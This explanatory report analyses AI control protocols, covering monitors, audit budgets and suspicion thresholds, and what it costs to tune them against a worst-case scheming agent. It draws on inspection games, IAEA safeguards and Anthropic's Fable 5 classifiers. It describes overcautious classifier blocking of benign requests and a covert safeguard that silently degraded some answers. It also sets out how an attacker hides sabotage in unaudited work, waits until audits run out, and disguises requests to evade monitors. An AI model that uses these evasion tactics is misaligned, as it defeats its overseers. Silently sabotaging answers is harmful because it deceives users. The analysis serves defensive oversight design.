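# What it costs to tune AI oversight against the strongest possible attacker

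## What it means to tune oversight against the strongest attacker

Companies now let AI systems write software, run programs and change files, often with no person looking at each step. In AI oversight, people and software monitor this work and stop or redo whatever looks dangerous. How strict the checks need to be depends on what the company expects to go wrong. They must be much stricter for a system that means to do harm, knows how the checks work and waits for its best opportunity than for an honest system that makes occasional mistakes. Stricter checks cost more money, take more time and reduce the amount of work that gets finished.

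### A coding agent under watch

Suppose a company runs an AI coding agent, a program built on a large language model, that edits the company's code on its own and proposes 200 changes a day. A separate program, the monitor, reads every change, gives it a suspicion score, and flags it if the score passes a threshold. An engineer can then audit the flagged change, which means reading it closely before it takes effect. The company can also block the change, or it can use deferral, which means handing the task to a weaker model that it trusts more because that model can't plan clever sabotage. The rules about who checks what, and what happens after a flag, make up the oversight protocol.

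The company's audit budget is the share of the agent's changes that trusted reviewers have time to examine closely. Ten audits a day would be a budget of 5%. The monitor's catch rate is the share of attacks that it flags before they do harm, and its false positive rate is the share of honest changes that it flags as suspicious. Lowering the threshold raises both. How severe this tradeoff is depends on the separation, which is the distance between the typical scores of attacks and honest changes, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores scatter around their average). A wide separation lets the company catch nearly every attack with one threshold while flagging little honest work. As the separation narrows, catching most attacks requires flagging a great deal of honest work too.

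To compare protocols, the company needs to measure how well each one protects against catastrophe and how much useful work it allows. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines two measures that the group has used in its own studies. Safety is the expected utility of the deployment (its value averaged over the possible outcomes) if the model is scheming, and usefulness is the expected utility if it is not. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* describes a scheming model as one that acts deceptively to pursue illegitimate goals while hiding its true capabilities and objectives. Redwood Research approximates safety by the chance of catastrophe given scheming, because a catastrophe would outweigh anything else such a model did. Reversing this measure so that higher is better, and extending it to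 malicious users, makes safety the chance that no catastrophe follows if the system or its user is trying to cause one. Usefulness is the value of the work done under the protocol when nobody is attacking.

Both measures are conditional, and neither includes an estimate of how likely an attack is. A company with an honest agent loses some usefulness to its protocol every day and may never benefit from the added safety.

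The same essay also offers another measure of usefulness, based on speed. It compares the developer's rate of progress toward its goals with the rate it would have if it ignored dangerous actions by its AI. On this measure, a safeguard might reduce usefulness by the same amount as a 20% slowdown of all the developer's resources, including staff and computing power. For the coding agent, the measure includes the hours a correct change spends waiting for an engineer while other work depends on it, which a count of finished changes can miss. The choice of measure matters if, as the essay supposes, the developer is willing to give up only a limited amount of usefulness.

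### An attacker who knows the rules

The strongest attacker knows the protocol and always plays what game theory calls a best response, the move that serves it best given what the other players do. Suppose that 20 of the agent's 200 daily changes touch network settings, and the engineers audit only those 20 because they think they are the most dangerous. The strongest attacker will put its sabotage in one of the other 180, and it can get around any fixed rule that leaves some changes unaudited in the same way.

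Formally, this is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a course of action and a follower observes the commitment before moving. Here the company leads and the attacker follows. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two real systems built on this model. One schedules police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and the other assigns US air marshals to flights.

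*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small game to show that a defender can gain by moving first and in plain view. In each cell below, the leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the leader does better with "up" whatever the follower does. The follower foresees this and plays "left," so the leader gets 1. If the leader can commit to "down," the follower's best response is "right," and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to choosing at random, with a 51% chance of "down" and a 49% chance of "up," the follower still prefers "right," and the leader's average payoff rises to 2.49. That payoff approaches 2.5 as the odds approach even.

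The lottery works only if the follower sees the odds and not the outcome. Conitzer points out that if the follower saw which action the leader had drawn, the leader could do no better than 2. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) makes the same point about a defender who monitors randomly selected network links. If the attacker can see the current selection, randomizing works no better than the best fixed arrangement. The strongest attacker on the coding agent therefore knows that engineers audit, say, one change in ten, but not which one. Similarly, cryptographers have long designed ciphers to hold even if the enemy knows everything about them except the key, which corresponds to the draw in a random audit.

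Announcing the odds of inspection can also deter violations. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover. The inspector commits to a public "roulette wheel" that decides, with a verifiable probability, whether to inspect in each period. In the game's solution, the inspected party acts legally while any inspections remain, then breaks the rules in every period left, up to the number of violations it wants. If a company lets its AI agent count the day's audits, the agent could likewise wait until they run out and then break the rules.

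An attacker may not actually see the defender's rules. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) sets out the standard reason for assuming that it does, which is that a defender who randomizes in the same way day after day becomes known for it. This argument needs an attacker who watches for some time before acting, as a burglar can. A coding agent that starts every task with an empty memory can't do this, although it might come across a description of the monitor in the files it works on.

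### Intent, skill, knowledge and coordination

The strongest attacker combines several separate assumptions, and a developer can relax any one of them while keeping the rest. The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine-learning systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. This report adds coordination, which is not on NIST's list, because a company may run many copies of one model at once.

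The strongest attacker's intent is to cause a catastrophe, and it gives up everything else for that. Much harm is done without any such intent. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* notes that the usual definition of insider risk, the risk from people with authorized access, also covers carelessness and honest mistakes. Even a hostile attacker's interests may not be the exact reverse of the defender's, and a defender who overlooks this can do worse as a result. In one example from Korzhyk and colleagues, a defender has a single guard for two targets. If she plans for an opponent who only wants to hurt her, she guards target 2, which guarantees her a payoff of at least −2. The actual attacker, pursuing its own interests, always prefers target 1, so she ends up with −1. If she had planned for that attacker, she would have guarded target 1 and received 0. The two ways of planning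 give the same answer when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

Skill is the ability to find the best move and carry it out without mistakes. An agent may know that it should hide sabotage in a dull file but write it so clumsily that the monitor's score jumps. In the terms above, less skill means a wider separation. Game theorists have built several models of attackers who respond imperfectly.

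An attacker's knowledge of the safeguards can range from complete to none. NIST calls an attack "white-box" when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption, which researchers make mainly to test systems against worst-case adversaries. It calls attacks with little or no knowledge "black-box" and describes them as the most practical. Korzhyk and colleagues model cases in between by assigning a probability that the attacker sees the defender's odds before acting. They prove that this probability doesn't matter in games where the attacker can strike only one target and a defender able to cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. In those games, the best plan against an observing attacker is also a best response to a rational attacker who sees nothing. Engineers who review one change at a time roughly meet the condition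 on the defender. So against a single act of sabotage, the company might lose very little by assuming that the agent knows the audit odds, at least in a model that leaves out the monitor's scores.

That result often fails when the attacker can strike several targets at once. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games for each of many settings. With one attack per game, the plan for an observing attacker failed to be an equilibrium plan against an unobserving one in fewer than 6% of games in every setting. With two or three attacks, it failed in many games across a wide range of settings. This is only indirect evidence about coordination, the ability of several attackers, or several copies of one model, to act on a common plan, because the study models one attacker with several resources. Still, it suggests that the assumptions about knowledge and coordination interact. A defender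 who assumes the attacker knows the plan may give up little if the attacker acts alone but much more if the attacker is a group.

A realistic attacker, unlike the strongest one, has limited skill, knowledge and consistency. Those limits are estimates based on the evidence and can be wrong.

### The cost of the assumption

Let U(π) be the usefulness of a protocol π, and let S(π, a) be its safety against an attacker a. For a required safety level s, the developer picks the most useful protocol that is safe enough:

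π(a, s) = the protocol with the highest U(π) among those with S(π, a) ≥ s

The cost of the assumption is the difference in usefulness between the protocol chosen for the realistic attacker and the one chosen for the strongest:

C(s) = U(π(realistic, s)) − U(π(strongest, s))

The cost cannot be negative, because every protocol that reaches s against the strongest attacker also reaches it against the realistic one. A developer who plans for the realistic attacker therefore has at least as many protocols to choose from.

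In an invented example, the coding agent makes 200 changes, 20 of them to network settings. Each change is worth one unit. An audit takes engineers' time worth a quarter of a unit and always finds sabotage. Auditing is the only tool, the attacker makes one attempt, and the company requires a safety of 90%. If the realistic attacker only ever tampers with network settings, engineers can audit 18 of those 20 changes, picked at random, and none of the others. The strongest attacker will target whichever changes are least likely to be audited, so engineers have to cover all 200 evenly, which takes 180 audits.

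| Protocol | Audits a day | Usefulness | Safety, realistic attacker | Safety, strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0 | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Tuned for the realistic attacker | 18 | 195.5 | 90% | 0% |
| Tuned for the strongest attacker | 180 | 155 | 90% | 90% |

Oversight in the last row loses 45 units, the gap between 155 and the 200 that the agent would produce with no checks. The worst-case assumption accounts for 40.5 of those units. The other 4.5 would be lost even if the company knew exactly how limited its attacker was. Comparing two protocols that reach different levels of safety would also blame too much on the assumption, since part of the gap comes from extra caution against the same attacker. The example is deliberately stark, and a good monitor could shrink the gap greatly. But the company risks the zero in the middle row if its picture of the realistic attacker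 is wrong.

### Reasons for and against planning for the worst

The main argument for the assumption is that what holds against the strongest attacker holds against every weaker one. Conitzer gives the formal basis, which game theorists call maximin. The defender supposes that, whatever lottery she chooses, the opponent will find the reply that is worst for her, and she picks the lottery whose worst case is best:

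max over σ of min over a of u(σ, a)

where σ is the defender's lottery, a is the attacker's move and u is the defender's payoff. The result is a floor. If the attacker blunders, or knows less than she feared, she does at least as well, and she needs no forecast of how it will behave. For a developer facing a kind of system that nobody has much experience of, this is a considerable attraction.

The main doubt is that most of the risk may come from attackers who are nowhere near this strong. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, raises it against the traditional model of computer security, in which a user must block every possible attack because a sufficiently motivated opponent will try them all. Even if there were two million attackers, two billion internet users would outnumber them a thousand to one, so most users cannot each have a persistent enemy. Criminals who want money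 must also expect to gain more than they spend, which rules out many technically possible attacks. Consistent with this, Allodi, Massacci and Williams, in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, used data from two million attack signatures and found that mass attackers favor a few easy exploits and are slow to adopt new ones. Herley also objects that if anything short of full protection counts as no protection, nobody can say which partial measures are worthwhile.

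This reasoning carries over fairly well to people who misuse a public AI service, since they too are a small minority among many honest users, and most of them have limited time and skill. It carries over less well to a misaligned coding agent, meaning one with goals its developer did not intend. The same model writes all 200 changes, so the company can't assume that most of them come from harmless agents, and the agent doesn't need to make a profit. Herley accepts the traditional model in high-assurance settings, and concedes that the case for relaxing it disappears where the asset is infinitely valuable or attacks cost nothing. A possible catastrophe is closer to that exception than a stolen bank password is. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* holds that defenses against human spies will not suffice against scheming models, but also that spies are more likely to appear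 than scheming models are.

Much of the evidence from deployed AI systems concerns human misuse, which Vassilev, in a NIST presentation, defines as deliberately bypassing the technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. This evidence is useful for estimating how much safeguards burden honest users, because a wrongly blocked request wastes as much of their time whatever threat the safeguard was meant to stop. It is much less useful for predicting how a misaligned model would behave, because a catch rate measured against people with limited time and skill may not hold for a model that works inside the company's own systems. Laboratory tests don't fully fill this gap. Models have misbehaved in adversarial experiments, but Apollo Research cautions that they won't necessarily do so once deployed.

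## How much auditing the assumption demands

The company in the invented example had to audit 180 of its 200 changes because it had no way to tell sabotage from honest work. A monitor's suspicion scores can reduce that number by an amount that depends on how much the scores of attacks and honest changes overlap.

### From suspicion scores to reviewer hours

Suppose the scores of honest actions follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of attacks have the same spread but a higher average, d, which is the separation. Reviewers audit every action that scores above a threshold t, and they recognize every attack they audit. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the catch rate is

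c = Φ(d − t)

Φ⁻¹ reverses this operation and turns a share back into a score, so a company that wants a catch rate of c must set its threshold at t = d − Φ⁻¹(c). The share of honest actions above that threshold is

Φ(−t) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − d)

Attacks are so rare that this false positive rate is also, near enough, the share of all actions that reviewers have to audit.

For a catch rate of 95%, Φ⁻¹(c) is about 1.64. With a separation of 2, the threshold is slightly above the average honest score, so 36% of honest actions exceed it. The table applies the formula to a developer whose agents take 10,000 actions a day, assuming each audit takes five minutes. Auditing every action would take 833 hours a day.

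| Separation | Share audited, 95% catch rate | Reviewer hours a day, 95% catch rate | Share audited, 99% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9% | 8 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 73 | 25% |
| 2 | 36% | 301 | 63% |
| 1 | 74% | 617 | 91% |
| 0 | 95% | 792 | 99% |

One person working an eight-hour day could do the audits in the first row at the 95% rate. Those in the last row would take about 99 people.

The stronger the assumed attacker, the smaller the separation. The attacker's knowledge matters as well as its skill, because an attacker that knows what the monitor looks for can search the many ways of doing harm for one that resembles routine work. At a separation of zero, the scores carry no information, and the company would do just as well choosing audits at random. An attacker could in principle even make sabotage look more innocent than the average honest change. The company would then ignore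 the scores and audit 95% of actions at random, so a 95% catch rate never requires more auditing than the last row shows.

Assuming the strongest possible attacker adds reviewer hours equal to the difference between that attacker's row in the table and the realistic attacker's row. If the realistic attacker has a separation of 3 and the strongest a separation of 1, planning for the strongest takes 617 hours instead of 73, which is 544 more. If the two separations are 4 and 3, the assumption multiplies the work by more than nine but adds only 65 hours. The largest increase comes in the middle of the table, between separations of 2 and 1.

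Many companies will have a fixed number of reviewers, and for them the assumption means less protection. With an audit budget b and a separation d, the catch rate is Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) + d). With its 5% budget, the coding agent's company catches 91% of attacks at a separation of 3, 64% at 2, 26% at 1 and 5% at 0.

These figures assume that scores follow bell curves. The small audit shares at the top of the table depend on very few honest actions having extreme scores, but real work may produce more of them. For example, an engineer who asks an agent to write a security test is asking for code that looks like an attack. If such tasks made up a few percent of the work, they would far exceed the 0.9% in the first row. The lower rows are less sensitive to this because their thresholds are already in the middle of the honest scores.

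### One attempt or many

The required catch rate itself depends on how many times the attacker has to try. If a single success is enough, the company has to catch that one attempt. When it audits at random, a 90% chance of doing so means auditing 90% of actions. If the attacker has to make n separate attempts and each has a probability p of an audit, the company catches at least one of them with probability

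1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attacker makes 22 attempts, auditing 10% of actions gives a just over 90% chance of auditing at least one of them. If the attacker makes only one attempt, the same chance requires auditing about 90% of actions. For a developer with 10,000 actions a day, that raises the daily auditing time from 83 hours to 750. With five attempts, the required audit rate is 37%.

Suspicion scores could reduce the auditing further. At a separation of 1, the company has to audit 61% of actions to catch 90% of attacks, but only 1.1% to catch 10%. The 1.1% figure assumes that the 22 scores are independent, which they probably aren't. If the attacker has found a form of sabotage that the monitor misses, it can use that form all 22 times. Random audits don't have this weakness, because the company makes a fresh draw for every action.

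Even then, the saving is real only if the early attempts do no lasting harm. At a 10% audit rate, an attacker that kept trying until someone caught it would get nine attempts through on average. The company could tolerate this if each attempt planted a small flaw that engineers could later find and remove, but not if the first success copied the model's files to an outside server. The strongest attacker won't make 22 attempts when one is enough, so a company that plans for it has to give up the saving unless the harm in question takes many steps.

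Nuclear inspectors plan for both patterns. The 2022 glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, distinguishes between abrupt and protracted diversion. In an abrupt diversion, a state takes a "significant quantity" at once, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. In a protracted one, it takes small amounts that add up to that quantity over an accounting period. Inspectors can find signs of protracted diversion by checking the books for the whole period, but to detect abrupt diversion they need to check inventories during the period.

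*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models a thorough year-end inspection that finds any violation with certainty, and less reliable interim inspections that serve only to find it sooner. The longer a violation goes undetected, the more the violator gains and the inspector loses. *Timely inspection and deterrence* considers cases with a critical time, after which detection comes too late to meet the agreement's purpose. A developer could likewise combine spot checks with a full quarterly review, but the review protects only against harm that the developer can still undo three months later.

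### Attackers with something to lose

So far the only use of an audit has been to catch an attack. Audits can also persuade an attacker not to try. Let g be what it gains if nobody notices and L what it loses if the company catches it, both compared with behaving honestly. At a catch rate of p, attacking is worth

(1 − p)g − pL

on average. This is positive below p = g/(g + L) and negative above it, so audits deter the attacker once the rate passes that threshold. An attacker that would lose nine times what it could gain needs only a 10% rate. If gain and loss are equal, the threshold is 50%. An attacker that doesn't mind getting caught has an L of zero, and the threshold is 100%. Audits can still stop it, but they can't discourage it.

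Avenhaus derives this condition for arms control and applies similar reasoning to ticket inspection on Munich's public transport. A passenger who doesn't pay saves the fare f but owes a fine b if inspected. Checking a share f/b of passengers leaves them indifferent between paying and not paying. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, that means checking one passenger in 20. Munich's rate was close to this, yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers recognized the inspectors before a check could begin, and that passengers' habits varied more than the model allowed. The correct average rate therefore did not ensure that the people most inclined to cheat were checked often enough.

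Deterrence can greatly reduce the time spent on auditing. At a separation of 2, a 95% catch rate took 301 hours a day. If the attacker would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, the company needs a catch rate just above 50%, which it can reach by auditing 2.3% of actions in 19 hours a day. If the company's estimate of the attacker is right, no attack happens and safety is close to 100%. If the attacker has nothing to lose, the company catches only about half of the attempts. Relying on deterrence therefore means relying on a judgment of the attacker's motives, whereas the earlier calculation depended only on its abilities.

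False alarms weaken deterrence, because an honest party that suffers for them has less reason to stay honest. In the model that Avenhaus uses, a false alarm rate of α and a cost of h for each one raise the required catch rate to

(g + αh)/(g + L)

False alarms also make it harder for an inspector to keep a promise to inspect. If everyone obeyed the rules, inspections would produce only false alarms, so an inspector free to decide each time would be tempted to stop, and violations would return. Avenhaus shows that an inspector can avoid this by announcing a false alarm rate in advance and sticking to it. The best choice is the lowest rate that still makes obeying the rules at least as attractive as cheating. Choosing that rate is equivalent to choosing the threshold on a suspicion score, because the threshold determines both the false alarm rate and the catch rate.

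It is hard to put numbers on g and L. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA expects deterrence to rise with its ability to detect violations, but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable," even though states have known interests and a long record of behavior. For a person who misuses an AI service, L may be little more than a closed account. For a misaligned model, L would most naturally be retraining or shutdown, but these are losses only if the model has goals that they would set back.

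Inspection theorists have disagreed about how hostile an opponent to assume. *Inspection Games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), treats inspection as a statistical test extended to include a strategic opponent. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on verification, questions the common practice of modeling the two sides as pure enemies, because both want to avoid false alarms and the inspected party obeys the rules in the vast majority of cases. Arms control officials complained more bluntly that analysts always assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has signed. Avenhaus replies that showing that inspections make compliance the better choice requires working out what cheating would bring. On this view, assuming that a violator would act strategically tests the protocol and implies nothing about how likely violations are. That defends the assumption as a method of analysis,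 but it doesn't establish that an inspector should spend money as if every party were about to cheat.

### Where to put the audits, and what punishment buys

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) applies the leader-and-follower model to organizations that audit their own staff, such as a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without good reason. The paper adds a punishment, x, which the hospital chooses along with its audit odds. The punishment adds to the attacker's loss, so in the notation above the threshold falls to g/(g + L + x). If g and L are both 1, a punishment of 1 lowers the required audit rate from 50% to 33%.

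In Blocki and colleagues' model, the hospital loses an amount proportional to the punishment level x whether or not it catches anyone, because heavy fines create a fearful workplace and reduce productivity. An AI service that bans accounts at the first offense may similarly put off honest users who worry about a mistaken ban. Replacing audits with heavier penalties also works only on attackers who mind the penalty, so it doesn't help against the strongest attacker as defined here.

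Their solution also helps against an attacker nobody can punish, because it avoids the waste of spreading audits evenly when some targets are worth more than others. Apart from special cases, each target other than the one the attacker prefers gets either no audits or just enough to make it as attractive as the preferred one. In the coding example, the company had to cover all 200 changes because sabotage was equally dangerous everywhere. Suppose instead that sabotage would do ten units of damage in any of the 20 changes to network settings and one unit in any other change. If engineers audit 18 of those 20 at random, an attacker there has a one-in-ten chance of doing ten units of damage. The expected damage is one unit, the same as the attacker could do with certainty elsewhere. So 18 audits reduce the expected damage from the strongest attacker by nine-tenths, which took 180 audits when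 every change was equally dangerous.

The savings in auditing end there. To halve the expected damage again, the company would have to audit 19 of the network changes and half of the other 180, for a total of 109. How much auditing the assumption requires therefore depends on whether the worst harm can come from a few places or from anywhere, and on how well the company knows which.

Later work brings the model closer to a real review team. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for several auditors who can each check only some targets, much as engineers can properly review only code they understand. It also lets the defender set a separate punishment for each target. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) considers one auditor facing many different agents, and notes that finding the leader's best commitment is computationally hard even with two followers. A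 company that runs many differently configured agents may therefore have to accept an audit plan that is good but not optimal.

### What nuclear inspectors assumed, and what they relaxed

The IAEA has long used explicit numbers for detection. *NPEC's Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, published by a US policy center, traces them to estimates that the agency's technical advisers submitted in 1977. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives a detection probability of 90% for the high level and 20% for the low level. The agency usually sets the false alarm probability at 5% or less, to limit the number of discrepancies inspectors must investigate. A report to the agency's board, IAEA (2014), adds a medium level of 50%. On the bell-curve model, 90% detection with 5% false alarms requires a separation of about 2.9. Inspectors can reach it by taking more samples and measuring more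 precisely, which a company reading an agent's code may not be able to do.

The agency combined these probabilities with severe assumptions about what a state could do. Under the 2001 rules, unless the IAEA had concluded that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities, it assumed that the state already had every facility needed to turn diverted material into bomb components, had tested the process, and had the non-nuclear parts ready. Such a state could build a bomb soon after diverting material, so inspectors aimed to detect missing plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month if it had not been in a reactor, and missing uranium that needed further enrichment within a year. The Safeguards Criteria, a checklist of inspection work for each type of facility, applied the same assumptions about capability to every state.

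This was a worst-case assumption about capability, but the agency never combined it with a 90% chance of detection everywhere. It reserved the higher detection probabilities mainly for material that a state could use directly in a weapon, which fits the logic of audit games. Even so, Roberts points out in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work if Nuclear Power Grows* that the time limits covered hundreds of very low-risk facilities, and that the agency lacked the resources to meet all the limits.

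In 2001 the IAEA began replacing its uniform checklist with plans for individual states. Its staff now work out the technically plausible paths by which a state could obtain weapons material, rank the steps along them, and set inspection effort to match. They also consider six factors specific to the state, such as its nuclear industry and how well it accounts for its nuclear material. Where the agency finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, it can inspect some facilities less than the checklist required. The IAEA reported in 2014 that the plans had made its work more efficient in the 53 states that had them, although an adjusted version of the checklist still determined most inspection work there. By the end of 2019 the agency had plans for 131 states.

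The change caused a serious dispute. *VCDNP's Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2020), a study from a Vienna research center, describes how some states began to challenge it at a board meeting in June 2012. Russia accused the agency's staff of making decisions "behind closed doors." Critics feared that politics or foreign intelligence would influence the findings. Some thought that judging a state's accounting system would count against developing countries, and several objected that "cooperation" was too vague to measure. The agency's advisers had already avoided the term "risk-informed," common in nuclear safety, because they worried it would suggest subjective judgments.

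In its 2014 report, the IAEA answered that the analysis of paths involves no judgment about a state's intentions and that the new approach gives states no new obligations. The staff also proposed to measure cooperation by concrete signs, such as whether a state files its reports on time and grants inspectors visas. After a year of consultations, members received this report much better than the previous one. Russia's representative still objected in October 2014 that states were expected simply to trust the staff's choice of information. VCDNP considers the fear of political bias unfounded, citing the agency's quick rejection of falsified evidence about Iraq, but accepts that the staff had explained the change poorly.

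The old rule was expensive, but under it the agency didn't have to defend an opinion about any particular state. Relaxing it took evidence and time. According to VCDNP, the agency takes four to ten years to first conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, and must then confirm that conclusion every year. A developer that replaces its model every few months would have to reach a comparable judgment much faster. It would also be judging its own product, and would save money on audits if it decided the model was harmless.

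## False alarms and blocked honest work

A flag takes up reviewers' time and also delays the engineer who needs the flagged change. If the company blocks suspicious work instead of auditing it, some honest work never gets done. A public AI service can't have people read every suspicious request before answering, so software usually blocks or redirects these requests at once, including some from users who did nothing wrong.

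### The price of the last few catches

Suppose a service handles a million actions a day, and ten of them are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest actions. On average, it catches 9.5 attacks a day and flags about 10,000 honest actions, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged actions is an attack.

In computer security, this argument goes back to Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Intrusion detection software searches records of computer activity for signs of a break-in, and nearly all of that activity is legitimate. Axelsson showed that the false positive rate therefore limits such software more than the catch rate does. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy without considering how rare attacks are.

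On the bell-curve model, a detector with these two rates has a separation of about 4. The service can make the same detector more cautious by lowering its threshold, with these results for a day's million actions:

| Catch rate | False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Added false alarms per added catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.36% | 9 | 3,600 | |
| 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 10,000 | 13,000 |
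| 99% | 5% | 9.9 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 99.9% | 19% | 9.99 | 189,000 | 1.5 million |

Going from 95% to 99% adds 40,000 false alarms a day and catches 0.4 more attacks. False alarms rise so steeply because the attacks that still get through look the most like honest work, and the service can't catch them without also flagging the work they resemble.

Whether that step is worth taking depends on how much harm one attack would do. If each false alarm wastes five minutes, 100,000 of them waste about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of one person's work. Losing that much work is reasonable to prevent a catastrophe but excessive to prevent a minor fraud. If the service faced one attack a day instead of ten, catching each additional attack would mean a million false alarms, or about 40 years of work. A cautious threshold can still be right when attacks are rare, but only if each attack would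 be very harmful.

The number of false alarms also depends on which attacker the service plans for. If it sets its threshold for a separation of 3 when the realistic attacker's separation is 4, it flags about 78,000 more honest actions a day than it needs to. In return, it catches 99.6% of the realistic attacker's attempts instead of the required 95%.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, openly accepted many false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offers only to vetted partners because of its skill at hacking and biology. Fable 5 is open to anyone but has classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for possible misuse. When a classifier flags a request or answer, a less capable model usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls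 a fallback. When developers connect their own programs to the model, a flagged request fails with a stated reason unless they have set up a fallback, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that some harmless requests would trigger them. It expected determined attackers, including criminals who could make money from cyberattacks. Before the launch, outside testers had found no general way past the cybersecurity safeguards, although the UK government's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one.

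Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It prohibits requests that mainly help attackers, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use," which includes penetration testing, where security professionals attack a client's systems with permission. "Low-risk dual use" covers work that tends to be defensive, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and "benign use" covers everyday tasks such as debugging. Anthropic doesn't consider low-risk dual use very concerning, but it deliberately has the classifiers block a large fraction of it. They also block some benign requests.

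Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of probably harmless requests a "safety margin" and gives two reasons for it. Classifiers make mistakes, so the company is more confident of stopping every harmful request if it blocks anything that isn't clearly safe. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks work only partly, and a user who gets slightly past the boundary reaches a routine defensive task that the company blocked only as a precaution.

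A partial bypass works like a disguise that lowers a request's suspicion score. If the threshold sits exactly at the score of the least suspicious dangerous request, even a slight disguise can let something dangerous through. If the company sets the threshold one standard deviation lower, it still catches every dangerous request whose disguise lowers its score by up to that amount. More skilled attackers have better disguises, so a company that expects them needs a wider margin, which flags more honest requests. In the example with a million actions, keeping the catch rate at 95% against a disguise that lowers scores by half a standard deviation raises the false positive rate from 1% to 3.4%.

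Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. It went furthest in biology, where it blocked almost every query. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and that the two can be hard to tell apart even without a disguise. For example, to make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

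Anthropic also blocked broadly so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. It estimates that waiting for precise classifiers would have delayed general release by weeks or months. Broad blocking gave users in other fields earlier access but left biologists effectively without the model. Some of the blocking at launch therefore resulted from releasing early rather than from planning for a strong attacker.

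Users quickly found that harmless requests could trigger the safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, although the same question soon got a normal answer. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, who found that the model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post." Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, reported that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards, although Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use. These anecdotes don't show how often such blocks happened, but they suggest that the classifiers sometimes reacted more to a request's subject than to its purpose.

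Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify some software vulnerabilities. This led to a US export-control order and the model's suspension until July 1. Anthropic judged that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin, because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

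A margin is meant to make small bypasses tolerable. If a developer has to close every one of them anyway, it ends up treating requests in the margin as if they were dangerous, and it blocks a larger number of honest requests. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks with several other companies. The scale gives its lowest rating to any bypass that offers attackers nothing beyond what their existing tools provide, regardless of its other features. If governments and competitors accepted a scale like this, developers might be able to leave some bypasses open.

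### Safeguards that users can't see

Fable 5 also came with a safeguard against helping other companies build the most capable language models. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up developers whose safeguards might be weaker. When the model detected such a request, it would deliberately give a less effective answer without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

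The policy caused an immediate outcry, and by June 11 Anthropic had apologized and announced that these requests would visibly fall back to a weaker model, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

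Suppose that each new wording of a forbidden request has an independent 5% chance of getting through. A user who sees every block can keep rewording the request and will succeed after 20 tries on average. To raise that to 100 tries, the company has to increase its catch rate from 95% to 99%, which in the earlier example means five times as many false alarms. If the safeguard is hidden, the same user gets 20 plausible answers and can't tell which one is sound. Testing them all could be slow and expensive, especially if each is a plan for training a large model.

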